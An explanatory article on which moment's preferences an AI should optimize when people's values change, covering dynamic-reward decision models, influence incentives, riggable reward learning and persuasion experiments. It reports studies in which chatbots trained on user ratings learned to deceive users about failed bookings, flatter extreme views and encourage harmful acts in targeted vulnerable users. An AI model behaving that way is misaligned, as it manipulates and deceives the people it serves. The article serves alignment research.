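# Which moment's preferences an AI should optimize, and how each choice can fail

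## Decision problems in which the person's evaluations change

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems do what people want. Most of their methods represent a person's wants as a single, fixed rule for scoring the system's behaviour. But people's wants change, and an AI system that someone uses every day can be one of the causes. A designer then has to decide which of the person's evaluations the system should serve: the one they had at the start, the one they have at each moment, the one they end up with, or the one they would have developed without the system.

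*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. It is not obvious which instruction the assistant should follow, and the case gets harder if the assistant helped change her mind. An assistant rewarded in training for Alice's future satisfaction could learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice would end up content, but in a way that her earlier self might have found horrifying.

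Such changes are common. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of evidence for them. Hunger and arousal alter how impatient people are, and people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their first preference was weak. Software can cause such shifts too. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the posts in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. Yet *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that applications of alignment methods often rely on a static snapshot of users' preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) likewise criticizes personalized assistants for taking the preferences they currently infer as their target.

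### The ordinary decision process

The usual model behind these methods is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes an agent acting over a series of steps. At each step, the world is in some state, s, and the agent takes an action, a. For a video recommender, the state might be what the user has watched so far and the action might be the next video. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, s′, which depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function, R(s, a, s′), assigns a number to each step. In alignment work, this number represents how a person evaluates what the agent did.

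A policy tells the agent what to do in each situation. The horizon, H, is the number of steps over which the agent adds up reward. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total:

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over the steps t = 0 to t = H − 1

Because the transitions may involve chance, the total is an expected one, an average over the possible courses of events weighted by their probability. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the methods that train agents toward this goal, also describes a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. Setting the factor to zero produces a myopic agent, which pursues only its immediate reward. A designer can leave the factor out when the horizon is finite and known, and the sums below omit it.

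An MDP has only one reward function, R, so there is only one scale for comparing policies, although several may tie for best.

### One reward function for each cognitive state

Carroll and colleagues extended the MDP to cover people who change. Their dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) keeps the MDP's states and actions and adds a set of cognitive states, Θ. Each cognitive state θ includes everything about the person that affects how they evaluate the agent's behaviour, such as their beliefs, emotions and preferences. The transition rule now gives the probability of each combination of next state and next θ, given the current state, the current θ and the action. The single reward function R becomes a family of reward functions, R(s, a, s′; θ), one for each θ.

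Two reward functions in the family may assign different values to the same step. Each function covers every possible step, including those taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore represent someone who is thinking clearly now and objects to what they would happily accept later under someone else's influence.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately define θ broadly. They take a person's reward function to be whatever the best available learning technique would produce when applied to that person in their present state, and existing techniques mix preferences up with much else. A program that learns from clicks will record a liking for clickbait, and one that learns from a poor chess player's moves may infer a wish to lose. Carroll and colleagues doubt that someone's reward function changes in any interesting sense when they have just eaten breakfast and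 so do not want another, but they leave the modeller to decide what counts as a change. Kanwal and Tran define θ more narrowly in their version of the model, tracking the person's beliefs about the world separately. They also separate the agent's actions from the design of the interface, on the grounds that designers and institutions control the design.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

The smallest useful DR-MDP has one state of the world, two cognitive states and two actions. A man named Bob starts out with no taste for conspiracy theories. At each step an AI system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing him the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing lets him return to his natural state, or stay there. Carroll and colleagues give his two selves these values:

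| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob and influenced Bob each evaluate the whole course of events. Natural Bob assigns −100 to every step at which the system shows the content, even if he would be a conspiracy theorist at that step and glad of it. Influenced Bob wants the content at every step, including any steps at which he has gone back to his old self.

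The Berkeley group invented the numbers, choosing ratings that seemed plausible for Bob to give if asked about each action in each condition. A toy case like this can prove that a given way of scoring the system can go wrong, but it can't show how often that happens with real users.

Some evidence suggests that the transition itself is realistic. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each discussed with a chatbot a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either for the theory or against it. With the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically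 significant. Participants also found the chatbot less adversarial, and its arguments better, when it promoted the conspiracy. This finding is closer to Bob's case than the shift in belief is, because it concerns how people judged the system's conduct, but approving of a conversation is much weaker than wanting conspiracy content at every step.

In the model, Bob returns to his earlier views after only one step of inaction, whereas Costello and colleagues used a second conversation in their experiments to rebut the chatbot's false claims. This brought average belief to 3.2 points below its starting level. Some systems also won't perform the "influence" action on request. GPT-5.2, a newer language model, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies.

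### Normative ambiguity

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it yields the highest expected total when θ scores every step, whatever cognitive state Bob is actually in at the time. Over three steps, a system that always does nothing scores 30 by natural Bob's values and −300 by influenced Bob's. A system that always shows him the content scores −300 and 300, respectively. One exposure and two steps of inaction score −80 and −100, while two exposures and one step of inaction score −190 and 100.

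The pattern holds at any horizon H. If the system shows the content at k of the H steps, natural Bob's total is 10H − 110k and influenced Bob's is 200k − 100H. Natural Bob's total is highest only if the system never shows the content, and influenced Bob's only if it always does, so no policy is optimal for both.

Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could come to have. An ordinary MDP is never ambiguous because it amounts to a DR-MDP with a single θ. A DR-MDP can also be unambiguous when the person's evaluations change. In another of their examples, inaction is worth 5 and action 0 to a person in one cognitive state, while in the other state inaction is worth 25 and action 20. The evaluations differ greatly between the two states, but inaction is worth more than action in each, so a policy of doing nothing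 is optimal with respect to both.

The definition classifies a problem as ambiguous or not, without measuring how much the selves disagree. Two selves who disagree over something trivial can make a problem ambiguous, just as Bob's selves do. In an ambiguous problem, "do what the person wants" no longer determines a policy, so somebody has to make a further judgment.

Most readers will side with natural Bob, because the content at issue produced influenced Bob's enthusiasm. A second example makes it harder to turn this intuition into a formula. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energizes her, or leave her alone, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana assigns 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Energized Diana assigns −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, and she wants the nudges even for times when she will be too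 tired to welcome them. The two cases are mathematically identical in Carroll and colleagues' model, so no rule based only on the states, transitions and rewards can favor both natural Bob and energized Diana. Carroll and colleagues partly accept the reply that the model omits whatever makes the cases different and that a fuller description might include it. But they doubt that designers could in practice elicit everything of that kind from people, especially as rewards.

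### The blank in the objective

A designer who faces an ambiguous problem needs an objective, a rule that scores a whole course of events. In a DR-MDP, a course of events records the state of the world, the person's cognitive state and the agent's action at every step. An objective U assigns a number to each such record, and the best policy by that objective is the one with the highest expected U. Most objectives that people have proposed share a form:

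U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; __ ), summed over the steps t = 0 to t = H − 1

This is the ordinary sum of rewards with the scoring θ left unspecified. Each choice of which moment's preferences to optimize is a way of specifying θ.

| Objective | Who scores step t |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step, θₜ |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start, θ₀ |
| Final reward | The person as they are after the last step |
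| Myopic reward | The person as they are at that step, with the sum cut down to one step |
| Natural-shift reward | Every self the person might have been at that step had the agent done nothing, each weighted by its probability |

A designer who is convinced that one θ is right could also use it throughout. Other proposals go beyond choosing a θ by restricting which policies the agent may use or by comparing policies according to all the person's selves at once.

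Even when the formula omits θ, the training procedure determines which moment's evaluations the system optimizes, whether or not anyone intended it. Most current methods maximize a plain sum of rewards, and the reward data always come from some person at some time. Clicks that a recommender logs as they happen reflect the user's evaluations at that moment, while a rating at the end of a conversation reflects the evaluations of a user whom the conversation has already affected. Treating θ as part of the state of the world does not avoid the choice either, as a later section explains.

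Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen a fixed objective U, any DR-MDP can be converted into an equivalent ordinary MDP, where a policy is optimal in one exactly when it is optimal in the other. The ordinary MDP includes the entire history in its state and gives no reward until the last step, when the reward is U for the whole history. Standard methods can then solve the problem, at least in principle, but they don't help the designer choose U.

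### What the model assumes

In the model, the designer knows every reward function and how each action moves the person from one θ to another. Real systems lack this knowledge. As Kanwal and Tran stress, cognitive states are hidden, and a system has to infer them from behaviour, feedback and language. Carroll and colleagues sketch how one might learn the reward functions by pooling data from many people, assuming that people who share a cognitive state evaluate things and change in the same way. They argue, reasonably, that the idealization strengthens their case, because if the choice between Bob's selves is hard even with complete information, better measurement will not remove the difficulty.

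A second assumption is that every θ in the set is reachable, meaning that at least one policy gives the person some chance of entering it. This excludes the perfectly informed and impartial self that some philosophers would let decide. Including such ideal selves could make more problems ambiguous but never fewer, because a policy would also have to be best by their standards.

Much of what follows also depends on defining an action that counts as doing nothing, because the model measures the agent's influence against it. This action is easy to identify for Bob, but harder for a news recommender, which has to display something. Carroll and colleagues model one by treating ordinary news as the inactive choice, because they think a ranking by readers' votes would show it by default. They concede that this is somewhat arbitrary.

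The reward functions score what the agent does in a given state of the world, but they cannot directly score a change from one θ to another. A person's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about which preferences to have or how these may change, can therefore enter only indirectly, as when natural Bob assigns a low reward to the action that would convert him.

Finally, adding up rewards assumes that a person's good over time is a sum of separate moments, which philosophers dispute. If different selves score different steps, the sum also assumes that their scores share a scale, so that 100 from influenced Bob exactly cancels −100 from natural Bob. Normative ambiguity does not require a shared scale, because its definition uses only each self's own ranking of policies. Multiplying all of influenced Bob's values by ten changes neither self's ranking, so their disagreement stays the same.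 But it can change which policy scores highest under an objective that adds the two selves' scores.

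## Influence, manipulation and stale evaluations

An objective that relies on a changing person's evaluations can fail in two opposite ways. It can reward an AI system for manipulation, meaning illegitimate influence on the person through, for example, deceit, pressure or exploiting a weakness. It can also score the system by a stale evaluation, one that the person has since abandoned for good reasons.

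Alice's fast-food order could involve manipulation or a stale evaluation. If her assistant soothed her worries until she stopped caring about her diet, an objective that counts her new wishes rewards the manipulation. If her doctor has since told her the original diagnosis was wrong, an objective that counts only her old instruction relies on a stale evaluation.

An old evaluation is not necessarily stale. Alice may still hold it, or she may have lost it only because the assistant manipulated her. But not every change a system causes is manipulation. To distinguish these cases, we first need a neutral way to say that a system has changed someone.

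### Influence as a departure from inaction

Carroll and colleagues compare what happens to a person under the agent's policy with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Over time, a person passes through a sequence of cognitive states, θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over these sequences when the agent always takes the inactive action. A policy π influences the person if it leads to a different distribution:

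P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it influences the person. If even one optimal policy leaves the distribution unchanged, there is no influence incentive.

Influence in this sense differs from change. Suppose Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist but would return to his natural state if the system did nothing. A system that keeps showing him conspiracy content then influences him, even though his views never change. This is the basis of reward lock-in. Conversely, a person can change completely without being influenced, if they would have changed in the same way anyway.

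The definition also ignores the size and direction of the effect. Under it, a system influences someone whether it makes them slightly more likely to take up chess or draws them into a cult.

### What manipulation adds to influence

Teachers and therapists influence people too, and their students and patients usually want them to. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main benefit of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. An objective that ruled out all influence would make such systems useless.

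Manipulation is often defined by how it works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason. Deception, or deliberately causing false beliefs, is a special case. On this definition, a chatbot that changes someone's mind with sound arguments persuades them without manipulating them, however large the change.

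Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, considered four features that might define manipulation by an AI system: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They found difficulties with each:

- A system with random settings could, by a very unlikely accident, behave manipulatively without any incentive to do so.
- Intent is hard to measure in a machine, but a definition that leaves it out may cover too much.
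- Covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, and reducing it seems useful whether or not it belongs in the definition.
- Deciding which influence is harmful requires a value judgment.

A DR-MDP contains none of this information, so Bob's conversion and Diana's workout look identical in it. It also doesn't contain the "good reasons" in the definition of staleness. The model can show that a person's evaluation has changed and whether the agent influenced the change, but somebody has to judge whether the change was legitimate. A later section covers proposals for making that judgment.

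### Gaining from a change or causing it as a side effect

A system might change a person because the change raises its score, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) would separate purposeful from incidental manipulation by intent, which it attributes to a system if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. However, it is hard to establish what counts as planning.

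*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a test that needs no evidence of a plan. The test represents a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. In the paper's example, a recommender chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by influencing the user's opinions.

The test is a thought experiment. Keep the posts that the recommender actually chose, but give the user the opinions that a different set of posts, d, would have produced. If X stands for the user's opinions and U for the recommender's score, the question is whether the expected score changes:

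E[U, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

A recommender has an instrumental control incentive on a user's opinions if, under every optimal policy, its influence on those opinions can change its score. Controlling the opinions is then a means of raising the score. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the score. The diagram alone cannot show how strong the incentive is, and designers have to know the causal relationships to draw it.

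Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, rather than for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase the recommender's reward. The prediction must not include the effects of earlier posts, so they suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered alone.

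The redesigned recommender can still change people. Someone with a mild interest in running may become obsessed with marathons if it keeps showing them running videos. Everitt and colleagues' concept deliberately excludes such side effects, whereas Carroll and colleagues' influence incentive includes them. For example, Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards an agent only for acting as randomly as possible. If random behaviour changes the person, every optimal policy influences them, even though the change does not increase the agent's reward.

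A recommender can also have an instrumental control incentive without an influence incentive. Suppose that any change in a user's opinions would make the user harder to please. The recommender has an instrumental control incentive because those opinions affect its score. But it has no influence incentive, because its best policy is to do nothing.

Some researchers have focused on removing direct incentives to influence people, assuming that influence as a side effect is usually less harmful. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this holds in many real settings, and they cite a simulated recommender as a counterexample. An agent that deliberately pushes people toward a particular state will probably do so more reliably than one that does it by accident, but the person may end up in the same state either way.

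### A dilemma for the designer

If an agent's score depends on evaluations that it can alter, altering them can raise the score. Influenced Bob's top score is far higher than natural Bob's, so an agent scored by whichever Bob is present has a reason to convert him. If the score instead depends only on evaluations that the agent cannot alter, such as those Bob held at the start, this reason disappears. But the agent may then ignore changes to his evaluations that Bob has good reason to make.

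An agent can respond to what people tell it without having a reason to tamper with what they say, although the dilemma seems to imply otherwise. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows this for agents that learn which reward function to pursue while already acting on what they have learned. The paper defines a learning process as a rule that gives each candidate reward function a probability, based on everything the agent has done and observed.

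The running example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent recommends. The banker's reward function is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor's yields 1. Whether the child is really learning anything depends on what the parents would say.

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. This learning process is riggable, which means the agent's policy affects the reward function it should expect to end up with, averaged over the possible outcomes.

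Now suppose that the parents agree, but the child does not know on what. Asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. This process is uninfluenceable, because the reward function depends only on the environment, μ, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in:

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | history), summed over the possible environments μ

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still exploit some unriggable processes. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it receives a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does better to swap, because losing on purpose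 is much easier than winning.

### The robot and its parents

Armstrong and colleagues then replaced the child with a simulated robot on a small grid. Money is one square to the north, a stethoscope one square to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The money is worth 10 if the banker's reward function is correct, and the stethoscope is worth 1 if the doctor's is.

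The standard robot treats both careers as equally likely until it visits a parent, then adopts that first parent's answer. The researchers compared it with a "counterfactual" robot, whose correct reward function is determined by what the mother would say if asked. They scored both robots by the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | What the standard robot learns to do | Standard robot's score | Counterfactual robot's score |
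|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard robot makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it could already predict, because the banker's reward function counts only once the robot has heard the answer. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would commit it to the less rewarding career. In the third, it asks the father only because he is closer, so it pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree.

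The last case is the counterexample to the strong form of the dilemma. The robot goes north if it hears "banker" and south if it hears "doctor", so it responds fully to the evidence. But it can't make the easier answer more likely, because both parents report the same fact.

Uninfluenceable learning protects the agent's target, but an agent with a fixed target can still change people as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues use a similar term differently, calling a person's reward function uninfluenceable when no available policy could alter how it develops.

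### What the fixed fact could be

To apply this solution to a person whose values change, a designer needs a fact about the person that the agent cannot influence. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the options with instructions in an envelope. An agent that must follow the instructions written an hour ago cannot alter its target. An agent that must follow whatever the envelope contains an hour from now can write the instructions itself. If the agent must instead follow what people would have written had they never switched it on, it again cannot alter its target.

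The old envelope corresponds to the person's initial evaluations, which can go stale. The future envelope corresponds to their later evaluations, which the agent can manipulate. The hypothetical envelope reflects changes the person would have made anyway, but it leaves out anything they came to value for good reasons by learning from the system.

An AI could also optimize what the person would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. Alice's assistant would then count her doctor's new diagnosis as evidence about its target, but would not count a craving it had encouraged. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could ever learn such a target. Designers would need either a correct model of every way in which people's feedback departs from what they truly want, or a way to put people in an ideal state of mind before asking them. Carroll and colleagues also question whether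 each person has a single true reward function.

That last doubt matters most when people acquire new values. Someone who changes their mind about a medicine after reading the trial results may have had the same goal all along, to get well. But someone who comes to love opera after years of listening may have acquired a taste they didn't have before, in which case there may be no earlier fact for the agent to learn.

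Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process which humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers must settle a great deal in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". But the most obvious protection against staleness is to let people revise the target later. The dilemma therefore remains a practical problem, even though it isn't logically necessary.

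### How strongly AI systems now shift opinions

The practical danger of manipulation depends partly on how easily AI systems can change people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, shifted agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

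The advantage seems to come from the volume of information. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with participants' sense that their partner had lied (r = 0.05), which is a problem for any objective that relies on people to report deception.

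In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 7 pence. Most of these effects faded. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on new donations.

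Participants in those experiments had agreed to take part in a persuasive conversation. To test persuasion in ordinary use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). After four weeks of normal use, they divided the participants into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

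Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects came to about 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The 1-point estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between covert and open persuasion. The researchers measured the 21-point shift immediately after the conversation, before it could fade, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument. But adjusting for those people raises the covert effect only to 0.068 standard deviations. The covert mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for open persuasion.

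In all of these experiments, the researchers told the AI systems to persuade, so the results show how much influence is possible but not whether a system that learns from people's evaluations would start persuading without being told to. Velez and colleagues found some evidence in each direction. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it, so an objective based on their satisfaction would have penalized the covert arguments a little. The researchers also generated openly persuasive replies to the opening messages of 437 covert conversations and scored both sets of replies with a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on those scores would favour hidden persuasion over open persuasion, although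 the test did not include replies that did not try to persuade.

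## Judging each moment by the person as they then are

A designer who worries about stale evaluations can always use the latest one. The real-time reward objective does this by having the person score each step as they are at that step:

U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), summed over the steps t = 0 to t = H − 1

If Alice's doctor withdraws the diagnosis and she decides she can eat fast food again, her new view counts from that moment on. This objective is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. What a forty-year-old man wants to do this evening seems to matter more than what he wanted at fifteen for his evenings at forty.

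Designers can also adopt the real-time objective without meaning to. A designer might try to avoid choosing between selves by treating the person's cognitive state as part of the state of the world, so that a single reward function covers every case. But that function must still give one number to a step that begins with the person in θₜ and ends with them in θₜ₊₁, and those two selves may disagree about the number. The most straightforward reading uses θₜ's number, which is the real-time objective. Carroll and colleagues object that this reading ignores θₜ₊₁ for no good reason. If the designer rejects it, however, the function remains undefined and they still have to choose between the selves.

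The real-time objective is also convenient to use with standard methods because a designer needs to add only the current θ to the state, whereas other objectives may require the whole history.

### When converting Bob starts to pay

As before, natural Bob assigns 10 to inaction and −100 to conspiracy content, while influenced Bob assigns −100 to inaction and 100 to the content. Bob starts out natural, so natural Bob scores the first step. If the system shows him the content, he becomes influenced Bob, who scores the second step.

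| | Total over two steps | Total over three steps |
|---|---|---|
| System never shows the content | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| System always shows the content | −100 + 100 = 0 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

The best policy over two steps is to leave Bob alone, but over three it is to convert him at once and keep showing him the content. Mixed policies do worse in both cases. Compared with leaving Bob alone, converting him lowers the system's score by 110 at the first step, from 10 to −100, and raises it by 90 at every later step, so it gives a higher total over any horizon longer than two steps.

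Natural Bob objects to all three exposures, but the real-time objective counts his objection only once, because he has already been converted when the other two are scored. A much stronger objection would only lengthen the horizon needed before converting him scores higher than leaving him unconverted. If natural Bob assigned −10,000 to exposure, that horizon would be 113 steps, which is less than four months of daily use.

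If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the same objective leads to reward lock-in at every horizon. Letting him recover would give a reward of −100 at the first step and only 10 per step afterwards, while keeping him as he is gives 100 per step.

Diana's case has the same numbers, so an AI trainer with this objective leaves her on the couch if it looks two steps ahead and nudges her to exercise if it looks further. Many people would welcome that nudge. The real-time objective favours moving people into whichever state produces higher scores, whether or not the influence is harmful.

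### Why long horizons favour influence

Carroll and colleagues prove that this happens in a whole class of problems they call two-reward problems. The person has two possible cognitive states, θ_old and θ_new, and starts in θ_old. They enter θ_new only if the agent takes a particular influencing action in a particular state of the world that the agent can reach, and they can never go back. There are finitely many states and actions, and nothing happens by chance.

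The theorem compares long-run averages. For a policy π that starts with the world in state s and the person in state θ, define

r̄(π, s, θ) = the limit, as h grows without bound, of (1/h) × the real-time total over h steps

Let s₀ be the starting state of the world and s′ the state immediately after the influencing action. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_old) > ε

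where the maximum covers all policies π₀ that never influence the person. Then, at every sufficiently long horizon, the real-time objective creates an influence incentive. In other words, if the agent can earn a higher average score from the changed person than from the unchanged one, every optimal policy will eventually involve changing them.

The reason is that a policy can go straight to the state where influence is possible, influence the person and then follow π. In a finite problem without chance, any fixed policy eventually repeats a cycle of steps, so its long-run average reward exists. The steps before the change affect that average less and less as the horizon grows. The influencing policy's average is therefore higher than that of any policy that leaves the person alone, by more than ε. At long horizons, its total reward over h steps is higher by more than ε × h, which exceeds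 any one-off loss of reward from changing the person.

Bob's case falls just outside the theorem because he can return to his natural state, although the arithmetic is the same. The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, and it applies to a good tutor as much as to a manipulator. It also describes optimal policies, which real training may never find.

### A policy that both selves reject

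Bob's selves disagree, so any policy will disappoint one of them. But the real-time objective can also recommend influence that every self opposes. In the earlier example, the original self assigns 5 to inaction and 0 to action, while the influenced self assigns them 25 and 20. The action puts the person in the influenced state, and inaction returns them to the original one.

Over three steps, the best policy by the real-time objective is to influence the person twice and then stop.

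| Who scores the steps | Inaction at all three steps | Influence twice, then inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Original self throughout | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 0 + 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Influenced self throughout | 25 + 25 + 25 = 75 | 20 + 20 + 25 = 65 |
| Whichever self is present | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 |

Each self prefers constant inaction by 10 points, yet the real-time objective scores influence 30 points higher. This advantage comes entirely from the influenced self's higher numbers. Suppose we subtract 20 from both of that self's numbers, leaving 5 for inaction and 0 for influence. The influenced self still ranks all policies in the same order, because its total for every three-step course of events falls by 60 points. But under the real-time objective, influencing the person twice now scores only 5, against 15 for inaction.

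The objective therefore assumes that a 20 from one self means more than a 5 from the other, which neither self's preferences can support. For this to hold, the selves' scales must share a zero point as well as a unit. A later section covers ways to put different selves on a common scale.

One could argue that the objective is right because the higher numbers show that the influenced person has a better life. Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility but would respect the selves' agreement. If the numbers measure happiness, the influenced state may be a real benefit that both selves overlook. But in this model, a learning technique infers the numbers from the person's feedback, so they could be higher only because the person has started rating more generously.

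### Is Bob's case a bad example?

Defenders of the real-time objective can similarly reply that if Bob's numbers are correct, he suffers one bad step and then enjoys every later step, so perhaps the system should convert him. On this view, we are uncomfortable only because we don't believe the numbers.

Carroll and colleagues answer that the reply depends on two assumptions, that rewards can be added up over time and that different selves' scores are comparable. They accept the first in their own objectives but stay neutral on the second. Even someone who accepts both would need to trust the method that produced the scores enough to compare one self's 100 with another's −100.

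A subtler defence is that natural Bob's score for the first exposure isn't negative enough. If becoming a conspiracy theorist would really be terrible for him, that score should reflect all the years that follow, so it should become more negative as the horizon grows. At a horizon of ten steps, inaction scores 100, while constant exposure scores 900 from influenced Bob plus natural Bob's negative score for the first step. Natural Bob could therefore prevent his conversion by scoring the first exposure below −800.

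Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, in which people misreport their preferences to get the result they want. If natural Bob can adjust his number in response to influenced Bob's, influenced Bob can do the same. He could raise his 100 to 1,000, natural Bob would then have to lower his below −8,900, and neither would have a reason to stop.

This reply works against a Bob who chooses his scores to get the outcome he wants, but natural Bob could sincerely consider his conversion far worse than a single unwelcome video. The model already represents that opinion as the −100 he assigns to each later exposure, and the real-time objective discards those scores. Moving them into his first score would fix the result, but only by letting natural Bob judge moments when he is absent, which the real-time objective was meant to rule out.

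### From clicks to thumbs-up

The real-time objective closely resembles that of recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximize a sum of rewards over time. The reward is usually a measure of engagement, such as clicks. Carroll and colleagues argue that such a system can acquire an incentive to influence people without anyone intending it, because it must model how users' tastes develop to predict their future clicks. A later section covers studies of these changes in taste in simulated recommenders.

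Chatbot developers can collect similar data by letting users give replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but users rate a reply only after it has affected them. If Bob rated his first conspiracy video after it had converted him, he would give it 100 instead of −100. The AI would then lose no reward by converting him, and would gain reward from it even at a horizon of one step. Few replies change anyone that much, but a reply can easily change someone's mood before they rate it.

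### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model trained on such ratings would learn to manipulate people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and rarely behaved badly. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot, then trained it toward the well-rated conversations and away from the badly rated ones. They used 128,000 opening prompts, and conversations lasted only one or two turns.

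| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage them, and sometimes advise them on how to do it |
| Travel bookings | Not hearing about a booking error that they couldn't see | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk them out of the trip |
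| Advice on a harmful action | The rest of the conversation, if they took the action and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge them toward it |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The third setting most resembles Bob's case, because the chatbot's advice leads users to do something that makes their later ratings more favourable. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. In the other settings, the chatbot mostly exploited users' existing wishes or their ignorance.

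Most real users of a therapy chatbot probably wouldn't reward it for encouraging drug use, so the researchers ran versions of the therapy setting in which only some users would. Even when these were 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour with them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The descriptions portrayed the susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also emerged without such explicit clues.

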